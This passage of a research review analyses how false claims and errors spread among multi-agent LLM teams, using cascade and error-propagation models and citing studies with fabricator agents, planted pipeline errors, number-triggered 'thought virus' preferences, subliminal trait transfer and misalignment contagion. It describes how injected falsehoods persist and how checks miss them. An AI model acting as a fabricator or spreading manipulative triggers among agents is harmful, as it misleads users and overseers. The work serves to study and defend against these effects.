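| First | 42% | 38% | 51% |
| Random | 49% | 57% | 56% |
| Last | 31% | 49% | 22% |

A random speaking order produced the most adoption in all three models, although it gives the seed less opportunity to influence the others than always speaking first. A count of exposures does not predict this result. Ju and colleagues suggest that an irregular order makes it harder for the others to become consistently suspicious of the seed. Having less opportunity could still explain the low figures for Vicuna and Gemma when the seed speaks last.

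### Claims that convince everyone or no one

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, several of them much more capable. Each group had one fabricator, which promoted a false claim, and five honest agents, which judged it for themselves. All six had private memories, exchanged messages and searched a small simulated web. In every round, the fabricator and any honest agent that accepted the claim each published an article on this web. The 540 claims were about invented entities, such as products. The table gives results for six of the models when every agent could message every other.

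| Model | Accepts when asked alone | Average acceptance after ten rounds | Claims accepted by all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 34.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 47.2% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 52.3% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0% | 68.3% | 66.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 87.7% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 96.0% | 94.8% |

The agents had little chance of refuting these claims. The entities were invented, so the original pages on the simulated web did not mention them, and the only articles that did supported the claims. Accepting a new product on that evidence is more reasonable than accepting a dinosaur in Yellowstone. Still, the Qwen models accepted 82 per cent of the claims that Yu and colleagues classed as impossible, compared with 98 per cent of the most plausible ones.

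The last two columns of the table are nearly equal, so few claims can have left the agents divided. For Claude Opus 5, the columns differ by 1.6 percentage points, or 0.08 agents per claim, so at most 8 per cent of claims can have divided the five agents. About 46 per cent convinced all five, and at least 46 per cent convinced none.

No single transmission probability (β) produces this pattern. In an independent cascade among the six agents with β = 0.14, about 46 per cent of claims gain no new adopter, but fewer than 3 per cent spread to all five other agents. The model can produce the pattern if β varies between claims, with values close to zero for some and high for others.

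The agents may also have reached the same verdict without persuading each other. The honest agents in a group ran on the same model and searched the same web with the same query. Yu and colleagues note that when everyone accepted a claim in the first round, the fabricator's articles may have been the main reason. Acceptance also stayed high when honest agents could not publish. A cascade model fitted to the totals would count some of this shared response as transmission between honest agents.

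Adding fabricators had little effect. With five honest agents, raising the number of fabricators from one to five increased acceptance from 84.4 to 88.5 per cent. One fabricator left 15.6 per cent of judgements unchanged. If five fabricators had acted independently, each with the same chance of success on every claim, they would have left about one in 10,000 unchanged (0.156⁵), but they left 11.5 per cent. Again, this is probably because some claims fail however many agents promote them, while others succeed with just one fabricator.

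The simulated web also limits what one can predict from a map of message links. An article by one agent can reach any other, whether or not the two exchange messages. Most models ended with similar acceptance rates in all three layouts that Yu and colleagues tried, although Claude Opus 5's rate ranged from 34 to 47 per cent. A cascade model of this system would need to include the web as an extra node that every agent reads and that retains every article.

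### After the source has gone

When Yu and colleagues removed the fabricator halfway through the simulation, acceptance among Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B agents changed by at most 0.8 percentage points over the remaining rounds, at every level of plausibility. The fabricator's articles stayed online and the honest agents kept their memories. Stored text had a similar effect in Ju and colleagues' study, where agents that later consulted saved chats gave the false answer in 27 to 51 per cent of cases on one dataset. According to *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), honest agents may also keep relaying false evidence after the deceiver has left.

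The average can stay stable while individual agents keep changing their minds. With five agents who all read each other, the SIS equation stays at 85 per cent adoption if β = 0.44 and δ = 0.15. In each round, about one adopter in seven drops the claim and an equal number of agents take it up. One would have to follow individual agents to distinguish this from a group in which nobody changes their mind.

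Without a defence, final acceptance was 84.4 per cent. When Yu and colleagues added articles refuting the claim to the web after the fabricator had left, acceptance was 57.1 per cent, and when they sent a correction directly to every honest agent, it was 27.8 per cent. General precautions from the start did much less. Acceptance was 79.7 per cent with a reminder to think independently and 83.4 per cent when the original web pages were labelled as official. So δ, like β, depends on what the agents read. The direct correction also broke up many of the unanimous groups, leaving only 10.9 per cent of claims with the support of all five agents.

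Agents can abandon a false claim without finding the true one. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, adding observers with no first-hand evidence weakened agreement on the false answer, but the groups became uncertain instead of agreeing on the correct one. In a model with only two states, this would count as recovery.

Other agents can also help an agent recover. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that agents often keep answers they got from misinformed peers, but that a majority can often steer misinformed agents back to the correct answer. The SIS model leaves out this influence because its recovery rate, δ, is constant. A better model would need both an adoption curve and a recovery curve, which would give the probability that an agent drops a claim for each number of peers who reject it. Yu and colleagues' simulations track every agent's stance in every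 round, so similar runs could supply the data for both curves.

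## Does an error stay the same as it passes from agent to agent?

Adoption and recovery curves treat a claim as the same item throughout. That works for "use version 2 of pandas", which an agent either relies on or doesn't, but less well for a number. Suppose a company's costs fell from $100 million last year to $96 million this year, but a research agent writes $108 million for this year. An analyst agent calculates that costs rose by 8 per cent, when they fell by 4. A writer agent leaves out the figures and reports that the company is struggling to control its costs. Anyone searching the report for "$108 million" would conclude that the error was gone, but the report would still give its readers a false belief that is harder to check than the original number.

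If the model allows only a yes-or-no state, the modeller has to record that the writer either adopted the $108 million figure or dropped it, and neither is right. This matters because the next agent's reaction depends on the form the error takes. Suppose a reviewer lets through 25 per cent of wrong numbers but 90 per cent of wrong conclusions in prose. If half the errors arrive in each form, the measured transmission probability, β, is 0.575. If an editor then joins the team and turns every number into prose, β rises to 0.90, although the reviewer hasn't changed.

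### Copying, trimming and hardening

Errors change little when agents only have to pass them on. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) sent briefs containing twelve invented facts through chains of six agents. Each agent saw only the previous message and had to restate the whole brief. With a strong model, the last message conveyed at least 97 per cent of the facts on average, whatever the message format. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it conveyed between 61 and 82 per cent.

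Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one halfway along the small model's chains. The wrong name survived the remaining three agents in 83 to 100 per cent of chains, depending on the format, or at least 94 per cent per handoff. The correct name survived about as often in matching chains without the replacement, and the swap did not detectably damage the other eleven facts. A fixed β per link would describe this error well. But nothing else in the brief contradicted the wrong name, so the agents had no way to correct it.

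Agents alter a text more when they can choose what to keep. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a news story through 100 agents, each told to share the important parts with the next. On average, 8.8 of the story's 26 details survived. Names and places tended to persist, while hedges, quotations and attributions disappeared. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the number of details settled at about nine. A constant rate of loss can't produce this pattern, because a rate that cut 26 details to nine in 20 steps would leave almost none after 100.

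Rewriting can also make a claim sound firmer. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and a sixth model judged whether each new sentence expressed more or less certainty than the original. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 per cent of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five. For the scientific sentences, most of the change came with the first paraphrase. Telling the models to preserve certainty made increases and decreases about equally common, but the certainty of about 40 per cent of the scientific sentences still changed.

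Ghafouri and Ferrara found that texts that started with different levels of certainty converged on moderate confidence. The two results are compatible if hedged claims become firmer and very confident ones become softer. In a cascade, β for a hedged claim could then rise with each handoff. Human readers rated the texts at the end of Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains as more credible than the originals, but whether agents react the same way is an open question.

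### How a wrong number disappears from view

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) follows errors through a pipeline like the one in the costs example. A researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into a short report, and a reviewer checks the report for internal consistency. Each agent sees only the previous agent's text, so the reviewer can't consult the filings. Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures in the researcher's output, dollar amounts by 15 to 40 per cent and percentages by 3 to 12 points. They call these planted errors hallucinations, the usual term for false or unsupported statements by a language model.

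After each stage, GPT-4o checked the text for the errors without access to the correct values, and a program compared the numbers with reference figures.

| Text examined | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

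By the final report, 23.7 per cent of the errors escaped both detectors. Singh and Pawar attribute this to the errors changing form, from a raw number to a derived figure, then to part of a narrative, and then to a conclusion the reviewer has approved.

However, a detector also misses a figure that the writer has left out. In a second pipeline, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Singh and Pawar recorded whether each altered figure was still in the text. It was present in 96.8 per cent of cases at the start, 92.2 per cent after the analyst, 65.9 per cent after the writer and 60.7 per cent after the reviewer. The errors in the "snowball" therefore don't grow in number, and those that survive become harder to recognise. Even this count can mislead, since a figure may disappear after the analyst has used it to calculate something else.

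The three handoffs preserved 95, 71 and 92 per cent of the figures that reached them. A single β of 0.86 would give the right final share but would predict 83 per cent after the analyst instead of 92. Giving each link its own β would match all three handoffs, but those values would be specific to an analyst who calculates and a writer who summarises, and would probably change if the two roles did different work.

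### What the escape probabilities measure

Singh and Pawar model the changes as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one. Its four states are raw fact, derived figure, narrative and invisible error. To estimate its probabilities, they placed a checking program, or gate, at each of the three handoffs. The gates missed 24.6, 48.3 and 89.3 per cent of the altered figures, and these rates are the estimated escape probabilities.

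These rates measure how often a checker misses an error, not how often an error changes form. They also overstate how quickly checking becomes harder. The published error margins imply that each percentage is a share of all 346 altered figures, but agents dropped many of these along the way, leaving only 70.2 per cent at the second gate and 24.6 per cent at the third. If every detection involved a figure that was still present, the escape probabilities for the figures that reached each gate were 22, 26 and 57 per cent. Errors in the writer's prose are still the hardest to catch, but errors in derived figures are only slightly harder to catch than errors in raw ones.

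Singh and Pawar multiply the gates' escape probabilities to predict that 10.6 per cent of errors will get past all three, but 23.1 per cent did. All the gates used the same matching method, so a figure in a format that one gate couldn't match was likely to escape the others too. The first gate alone caught 75.4 per cent, and the other two raised the total only to 76.9 per cent.

In the first pipeline, the detectors missed 30 of the 346 errors at one stage and found them at a later one, so errors did not always become harder to detect as they passed along. A chain of states in which errors can only move from detectable to undetectable can't produce such cases.

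The gates still worked well as an intervention, reducing the share of altered figures in the final report from 60.7 to 16.2 per cent, whereas a single check after the reviewer left it at 58.4 per cent. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method, but their design favours this result because the final check could detect errors but not change the report. A fairer test would let the final check send the report back for correction.

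A simple recovery rate also overstates how quickly and completely errors were corrected. After the first gate, at least 46 per cent of the altered figures remained in the analyst's text despite being flagged as wrong. Of the 266 errors the gates caught, 87 disappeared without being replaced by the correct figure, which left gaps in the reports.

### Why another chain reduced errors

Hallucination declined in another set of chains, in which two or three agents answered questions on ten subjects. Each agent read the original question and all the earlier answers before writing its own. Each answer received a hallucination score from 0 to 1, based on a comparison with reference facts and a language model's judgement of each claim. Across 250 three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.42 for the first answer to 0.27 for the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

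Between one answer and the next, the agents corrected or weakened 55 per cent of the tracked claims, left 21 per cent as they were and made 7 per cent worse. They deleted another 11 per cent and "overcorrected" 4 per cent, which means they distorted or removed true claims. These deletions and overcorrections help explain how the score could improve while accuracy declined.

Part of the improvement came from a change of model. Each model's average score matches the average for one position in the chain, so GPT-5.3 evidently wrote every first answer in these runs and Llama-3-70B every third. In a further test that varied the order, the final score was about 0.33 when GPT-5.3 came last and 0.27 when Llama did. GPT-5.3 therefore scored about 0.09 lower as the third agent than as the first, which suggests some real correction. The other 0.06 of the fall came from ending the chain with Llama.

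Two differences between the designs explain most of the contrast. Singh and Pawar's later agents couldn't see the filings, and no model could be expected to know a particular company's exact costs in a particular year. In the other chains, every agent could see the question and draw on its training for facts about DNA or photosynthesis. The agents' tasks also differed. Agents that revise the same answer have a reason to look for mistakes, while an analyst or a writer has to turn the material into something else. Zeng similarly argues that information collapses along a chain only when agents must transform it or the model is weak.

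The measurements also make the results look more opposed than they are. The hallucination score is an average over the claims in an answer, so deleting a doubtful claim can lower it. Singh and Pawar's detection rates fall when an error becomes harder to find or disappears. Their pipeline also lost errors when measured simply by whether the planted figure was still there. A cascade model would need a recovery rate, δ, that depends on an agent's role and on whether it can see the original source.

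### Following changes instead of adopters

A cascade model can have a separate state for each form of an error. With four forms, each link would need a four-by-four table of probabilities instead of one β, and someone would have to sort every message into one of the forms. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the sorting by measuring how much an error changes each message. Its model is called REPA, short for Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents.

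REPA compares two runs of the same team on the same question, one clean and one with an inserted error. A scoring model rates the difference between corresponding messages from 0 to 1 for each of four error types: factual errors, hallucination, unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance to the task. Each agent gets four scores for the change in its input and four for the change in its output.

For each agent, REPA then fits two matrices. The first, A, converts the differences that reach the agent, from the inserted error and from its colleagues' messages, into the difference in its complete input. The second, M, converts that into the difference in its output:

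input = A × arriving differences,

output = M × input.

Fitting the two separately makes it possible to tell an agent that receives a lot of error from one that handles it badly. To make a forecast, REPA starts with the measured difference where the error enters and works through the team in order. Each agent's predicted output becomes part of the next agent's input. If agents speak in several rounds, each turn counts as a separate step, so there are no loops.

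This example has two agents, an analyst and a writer, and only two error types. The inserted error has a factual difference of 0.40 and adds no unsupported claims. In the table, f and u are the two differences in the previous row.

| Step | Rule for factual difference | Rule for unsupported claims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's input | – | – | 0.40 and 0 |
| Analyst's output | 0.75f | 0.5f + 0.5u | 0.30 and 0.20 |
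| Writer's input | 0.8f | 0.8u | 0.24 and 0.16 |
| Writer's output | 0.5f | 0.5f + u | 0.12 and 0.28 |

The factual difference has shrunk by 70 per cent, but the unsupported claims have grown from zero to 0.28. Multiplying the matrices shows that the team as a whole passes on 0.3 of any factual difference and turns another 0.7 into unsupported claims. Inserting the same error directly into the writer's input would give 0.20 of each. A model with a single state per agent would hide both the change in the type of error and the effect of where the error enters.

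When an error can reach the final answer by several routes, REPA adds up their contributions. The cascade equation that Xie and colleagues fitted behaves in much the same way early in a spread, with one β in place of REPA's matrices. Their full equation levels off as adoption approaches 100 per cent, but REPA's does not, so if three agents each contribute 0.4, REPA predicts 1.2 on a scale that ends at 1. REPA also can't represent an S-shaped response. Because it allows no negative coefficients, a larger error in an agent's input can never reduce the predicted change in its output. REPA therefore rules out backfire, as classical models do.

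### How well REPA predicts

Yu, Lu and colleagues tested REPA on new questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They used six workflows and three Qwen models, and ranked the experimental conditions by how strongly the inserted errors changed the final answer. They compared REPA with three regressions that predict the final difference directly from the inserted one. The table averages the results over the three models.

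| Method | Rank correlation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| One coefficient for everything | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| One coefficient per error type | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Direct regression with a full matrix | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| REPA | 0.84 | 0.23 |

REPA is much better at ranking the conditions, but only slightly better at predicting the size of the changes. The same weakness appears in ErrPropBench-10, a benchmark by Yu, Lu and colleagues with 150 questions on each of ten subjects. The average rank correlation there was 0.81. It was 0.93 for DNA, with a mean error of 0.02, and 0.82 for photosynthesis, with a mean error of 0.39.

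None of the methods in the comparison is a cascade model, so the results don't show that REPA predicts better than one. The direct regression was also at a disadvantage because it used one matrix per workflow wherever the error entered, whereas REPA's calculation took the entry point into account. The entry point matters a great deal, since an error given to all agents at once reduced accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, compared with about 2 to 4 points for an error given to one agent. A cascade model with its own β for each link would also use the entry point and the workflow, so it might close much of the gap. Fitting one to the same paired runs would show whether it does.

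Another reason for doubt is that a language model produced the scores. Yu, Lu and colleagues checked their chosen scoring model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, against the combined judgements of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Agreement was 0.87 for factual errors but only 0.60 for hallucination, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The predictions in the table are based on an earlier scoring procedure that this check did not cover. That procedure also gave the scoring model information about the inserted error and instructed it not to treat that information as evidence. If the information influenced the scores for both inputs and outputs, it could have made the changes look more predictable than they were.

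The forecasts are also narrower in scope than the word "structural" might suggest. Yu, Lu and colleagues fitted the matrices separately for each model and workflow. The tests therefore show that REPA can predict responses to new questions in a workflow it was fitted to, but not that an analyst's matrices measured in a chain would still hold in a debate. The tests also used only Qwen models, so it's unclear whether the results apply to teams that run on other models or mix several.

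Yu, Lu and colleagues also used a related method to choose repairs. They disabled agents in six workflows and let each repair policy restore the original instructions of at most one agent. Their method raised accuracy from 0.17 to 0.31, close to the healthy teams' 0.32, and did better than restoring the agent whose output had changed most. But it works by comparing completed healthy and faulty runs, and it uses a separate set of fitted weights. It can help an operator find the agent that caused a failure, but to choose where to put a safeguard before a failure, the forward model would have to predict the effect of each possible repair.

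## What changes when agents share a base model?

A developer can run every agent in a team on one base model or mix several. Agents with the same base model may fail together because of their shared training, the common cause described earlier. They may also find messages from copies of themselves more or less convincing than messages from other models. Either effect can leave a whole team wrong, but an error passes from one agent to another only through persuasion.

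### Ten agents and one mistake

Suppose ten agents answer questions separately and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all ten are wrong on the same question with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Now suppose a common cause, such as a false belief from training, makes all ten wrong on 8 per cent of questions. On the other 92 per cent, each errs independently with probability e. Each agent is still wrong 10 per cent of the time if 0.08 + 0.92e = 0.10, so e is about 0.022. All ten are then wrong with probability

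0.08 + 0.92e¹⁰,

which is almost exactly 8 per cent. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses the same formula to model joint failures.

A cascade can produce exactly the same outcomes. Suppose one of the ten agents leads the team. It announces a wrong answer on 8 per cent of questions, and the other nine copy it. On the remaining questions, each agent works alone and has a 2.2 per cent chance of being wrong. In both teams, about 74 per cent of questions get no wrong answers, 16 per cent get one, 2 per cent get several and 8 per cent get ten.

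An observer who sees only the final answers cannot tell these teams apart, but the operator would need a different remedy for each. Blocking the leader's messages would prevent nearly all the unanimous failures in the cascade team and none in the other. Moving some agents to a different base model might reduce failures caused by the shared model, but it would not help agents that copy whatever the leader announces.

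### How often do models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random picks. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often in their errors. More accurate models also agreed more often in their errors, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for company and architecture.

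Random picking is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If models that miss a question choose its three wrong options with probabilities 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, two of them will agree 59 per cent of the time even if they choose independently. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline for each pair of models, based on how often other models that miss the question agree on a wrong answer. In a team of agents, a tempting wrong option is still a common cause of failure, whether or not the agents share a base model.

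Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured the dependence more directly. They asked 15 open-weight models 529 Fermi questions, which call for a rough estimate of a quantity, and collected about 350 answers to each question from each model before any communication. Measured in orders of magnitude, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91 across questions, compared with 0.59 for two answers from different models.

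On any one question, however, the answers of agents on the same model varied independently around the model's typical error for that question. Rerunning a single question repeatedly would therefore show no dependence between the agents. The dependence appears only across many questions, because the agents go wrong on the same ones.

If r is the correlation between agents' errors, the average of n agents' answers is about as accurate, in squared error, as the average of

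n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent agents. For thirty copies of one model, this comes to about 1.1 agents, and for thirty answers with the cross-model correlation it comes to 1.65. In practice, averaging the estimates of thirty copies reduced the error by a median of only 1.7 per cent. Fortuna and Bertalanič used models with up to 72 billion parameters and disabled their extended reasoning, so the figures may differ for stronger models.

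Correlations between pairs of agents do not determine how often a whole team fails. Three agents could each be wrong on half of all questions, with no correlation between any two, and all be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none. Chen proved the general point and tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models failed together on 5.2 per cent of the problems, while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3 per cent. The observed figure is only 17 problems, and grading faults may account for some of them, because the best model scored just 83.6 per cent, which is surprisingly low for a frontier model on this benchmark.

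The format of a question also affects how often models fail together. On 79 multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that every model got wrong. When the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, all of them failed on ten. Agents in working teams usually write their own answers, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often they all fail together.

### Different companies, similar errors

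Models from different companies can make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' responses. The errors of frontier judges from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between judges from Google's Gemini family. The correlation between frontier and open-weight judges was only 0.07. Similar capability therefore seems to matter more here than a shared provider, although the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

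*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Unexpected events make some correlation unavoidable among both models and people.

A mixed team can still do somewhat better than a uniform one. Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five models of similar accuracy and reduced the error by 6.6 per cent compared with teams running just one of them. But no combination of their 15 models did significantly better than a team running only the most accurate one. Chen found that a mixture of similarly accurate models beat repeated answers from the best model by 2.7 percentage points on average. Mixing models weakens the common cause of errors in these experiments, but replacing a good model with a worse one can cancel the benefit.

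### Agreement that looks like contagion

Discussion can make a shared mistake look as though it had spread from one agent to another. Fortuna and Bertalanič let agents read their teammates' answers and revise their own over two further rounds. In teams of five, the variation among answers fell by 93 per cent. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three agents gave the same number on at least half of the questions by the end. But the error that each model's agents had in common on a question fell by a median of only 0.9 per cent.

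The agents were mostly wrong in the same direction, and by similar amounts, before they read anything. Someone who saw only the last round might wrongly conclude that one agent's bad estimate had spread to the others.

A second set of runs included agents that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. Their accuracy improved as much as it did for agents that held discussions, but their answers moved further apart. The agreement therefore came from discussion, while the small gain in accuracy came from revising. Because of a software fault, some agents saw the wrong number for a teammate's answer, but excluding the affected teams did not change these results for teams on one model.

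A shared situation can also change agents that do not copy each other. Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, gave agents personality questionnaires before and after three-player games in which players could cooperate or exploit each other. When all three players had the same ordinary instructions, DeepSeek-V3.2's score for Machiavellianism rose by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. When one of the other two players had malicious instructions and the other had benevolent ones, it rose by 0.25. The difference of 0.11 is a better estimate of the other players' effect than 0.25, though ordinary players may also influence each other.

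### Are copies more persuasive than strangers?

A shared base model could also make a false claim easier to transmit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that agents on one model share blind spots, so they are less able to correct another agent's error. If a coding agent's model has learned to treat version 2 of pandas as the right choice, a reviewing agent on the same model is unlikely to object.

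The evidence on persuasion is mixed. Laustsen and colleagues compared judges that read a dissenting message from their own model with judges that read one from another model. The table gives the influence score for a peer on the same model, followed by the average for peers on other models.

| Judge | Sarcasm | Commonsense | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-27B | 0.97 / 0.86 | 0.76 / 0.78 | 0.96 / 0.87 |
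| gpt-oss-20b | 0.67 / 0.14 | 0.57 / 0.42 | 0.79 / 0.65 |
| Llama-70B | 0.51 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.69 | 0.56 / 0.71 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.42 | 0.54 / 0.46 |

Mixing models made gpt-oss-20b much harder to influence and Llama-70B easier to influence. However, the comparison is not quite fair, because the same-model scores come entirely from texts to which the model had given both labels over its ten runs. Two copies of a model could disagree only on those texts, whereas different models could also disagree on texts that each labeled consistently.

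Laustsen and colleagues' detailed results allow a closer comparison on texts where both the judge and the peer had given mixed labels. For sarcasm, a Gemma peer influenced gpt-oss-20b much less than a copy of gpt-oss-20b did (0.21 against 0.67), but for sentiment the two peers had about equal influence (0.80 against 0.79). Gemma and gpt-oss-20b influenced Qwen-72B more than its own copy did on all three tasks, although Qwen-72B appears slightly more resistant to other models in the table. For sarcasm, its scores were 0.58 and 0.59 with these peers and 0.43 with a copy.

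A developer therefore can't assume that mixing base models will lower β. Greater influence also isn't always harmful, since accuracy changed more favourably in mixed pairs than in same-model pairs.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Traits can also pass between models through training, which is easy to confuse with transmission through conversation. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a love of wolves, generates data unrelated to that trait, such as lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers sometimes acquires the trait. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) and reported it mainly when the teacher and student shared a base model.

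The effect is fragile in open-weight models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it depends on LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect was weak when the added set was very small or very large, and disappeared when all the model's weights were trained. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a model's context. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers about animals when the system prompt matched the one used in training, and in 13 per cent when there was no system prompt. Nief and colleagues could not explain the stronger effects that Cloud and colleagues got through OpenAI's training service, because OpenAI does not publish its method.

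If a developer trains a base model on data from a biased teacher model and then runs ten agents on it, all ten may have the bias before they exchange any messages. The bias passed from one model to another during training, but for the team it is a common cause, so a cascade among agents describes it poorly.

*Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested a related effect in conversation, without any training. Some three-digit numbers make a model more likely to name a particular animal. For example, 613 makes Qwen2.5-7B more likely to name lions. The researchers told the first of six agents in a chain to love such a number and spread that love. Each agent then wrote to the next, and the researchers asked all six about their favourite animal. They discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal itself.

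Talking about almost any number could change the answers, so the most important comparison is with randomly chosen numbers. On average, the numbers linked to lions made the first agent name lions 20 times as often as random numbers did. That factor fell to 6.3 for the second agent and 2.1 for the sixth. The effect was less reliable for other animals, and at the end of the chain it was statistically significant for only three of the ten. In a shorter chain, numbers chosen to encourage or discourage truthful answers changed the third agent's accuracy on a test of common misconceptions by only 0.4 percentage points on average.

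Here the agents pass the number to one another, and the preference for lions comes from how the model reacts to it. Weckbecker and colleagues expect these associations to differ between models, but they did not test teams that mix models. If they are right, an agent on another model could pass on the number without acquiring the preference. A cascade model that records only the preference cannot represent such a carrier, because it assumes that only agents with the preference can spread it.

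### Adding a common cause to a cascade model

A modeller can add a common cause by changing how the cascade starts. Let z be the probability that the common cause affects a question. The starting probability of error is then

s(i,0) = a if the common cause is present, and e if it is absent.

In the ten-agent example, z is 0.08, a is 1 and e is about 0.022. The modeller runs the usual cascade equation once starting from a and once starting from e, then averages the two results with weights z and 1 − z. Averaging the starting values before the run would remove the common cause again, because every agent would start with a 10 per cent chance of error.

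The order makes a large difference. Suppose each of the ten agents reads the other nine agents' answers once, with β = 0.3. On questions that the common cause affects, every agent is already wrong. On the others, the share of wrong agents rises from 2.2 to 7.8 per cent, which raises the overall share from 10 to 15 per cent. A modeller who treated the initial errors as independent would predict 32 per cent, because the same number of errors would be spread over more questions, and more agents with the right answer would read a wrong one.

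The same misunderstanding distorts estimates of β. If the modeller observed the rise from 10 to 15 per cent and assumed independent initial errors, the fitted β would be 0.065 instead of 0.3. Without a record of the initial answers, the modeller might overestimate β by attributing the unanimous failures to transmission and conclude that it was close to 1.

Agents may also be susceptible to the same messages, so β may need to depend on a common cause as well. This can happen even when the agents run on different models. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves that such agents, hit by independent shocks, can still face a common risk that diversification does not remove. This risk arises when the strength of their response to peers varies with their environment. For example, a tight deadline might make every agent less likely to check what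 its colleagues write.

To estimate z, a modeller needs each agent's answers to many different questions, recorded before the agent reads any messages. In the ten-agent example, 100 questions would produce about eight unanimous failures, whereas independent errors would produce practically none. That is enough to detect the common cause, but estimating its frequency with a standard error of one percentage point would take about 740 questions. If agents usually but not always make the same mistakes, asking each question several times would help separate a shared tendency from chance.

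Measuring a shared susceptibility also requires messages, so an experimenter could send the same false claims to each agent separately and check whether the agents accept the same ones. To measure transmission in the working team, the experimenter could plant a false claim in one agent in a random half of the runs. The common cause would be equally likely in both halves, so the difference in the other agents' errors would measure the planted claim's effect. Repeating the test with the links between those other agents blocked would show how much of the effect came from them passing the claim to each other.

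## Does the communication network matter in the way cascade models predict?

An operator can block links between agents for an experiment or build a team with fewer links from the start. In a cascade model, every link is another chance for an error to spread, so fewer links should mean fewer errors. Earlier experiments supported two related predictions, that errors spread further from a hub than from an outlying agent and that claims that need several endorsements spread more easily in clustered networks. The effect of the number of links is harder to predict, because a new link may increase a sender's total influence or divide the same influence among more readers.

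### When extra links add influence

Niu and colleagues modelled the spread of a false claim by assigning each agent one of four states. A susceptible agent has neither the claim nor a correction in its context. An exposed agent has received the claim but has not asserted it or passed it on. An infectious agent asserts the claim, uses it or passes it on as true. A corrected agent rejects the claim and still has the evidence against it, but becomes susceptible again if it loses that evidence. An exposed agent can also reject the claim without ever spreading it.

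The claim can take hold if its reproduction number, R, is above 1. When all agents are alike,

R = qτρ(A).

Here τ is the average number of times an adopter exposes each of its readers before it corrects itself, and q is the chance that an exposure leads to adoption. If every agent has the same number of links, the spectral radius ρ(A) is that number. When agents differ, R is the spectral radius of a matrix whose entries give the expected number of times one agent converts another.

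In one of the paper's examples, 32 agents have q = 1/3 and τ = 0.12. With 16 links per agent, R is 0.64 and the claim tends to die out. With 30 links, R is 1.20.

This calculation keeps τ the same for every link. If each sender instead has a fixed budget of b exposures and divides it equally among its d readers, each link carries b/d exposures. Then R = q × (b/d) × d = qb, which doesn't depend on the number of readers. Niu and colleagues proved that this holds on any network in which every agent has at least one reader, even if some agents have many more readers than others. Early in the spread, an adopter produces qb new adopters on average, wherever it is in the network.

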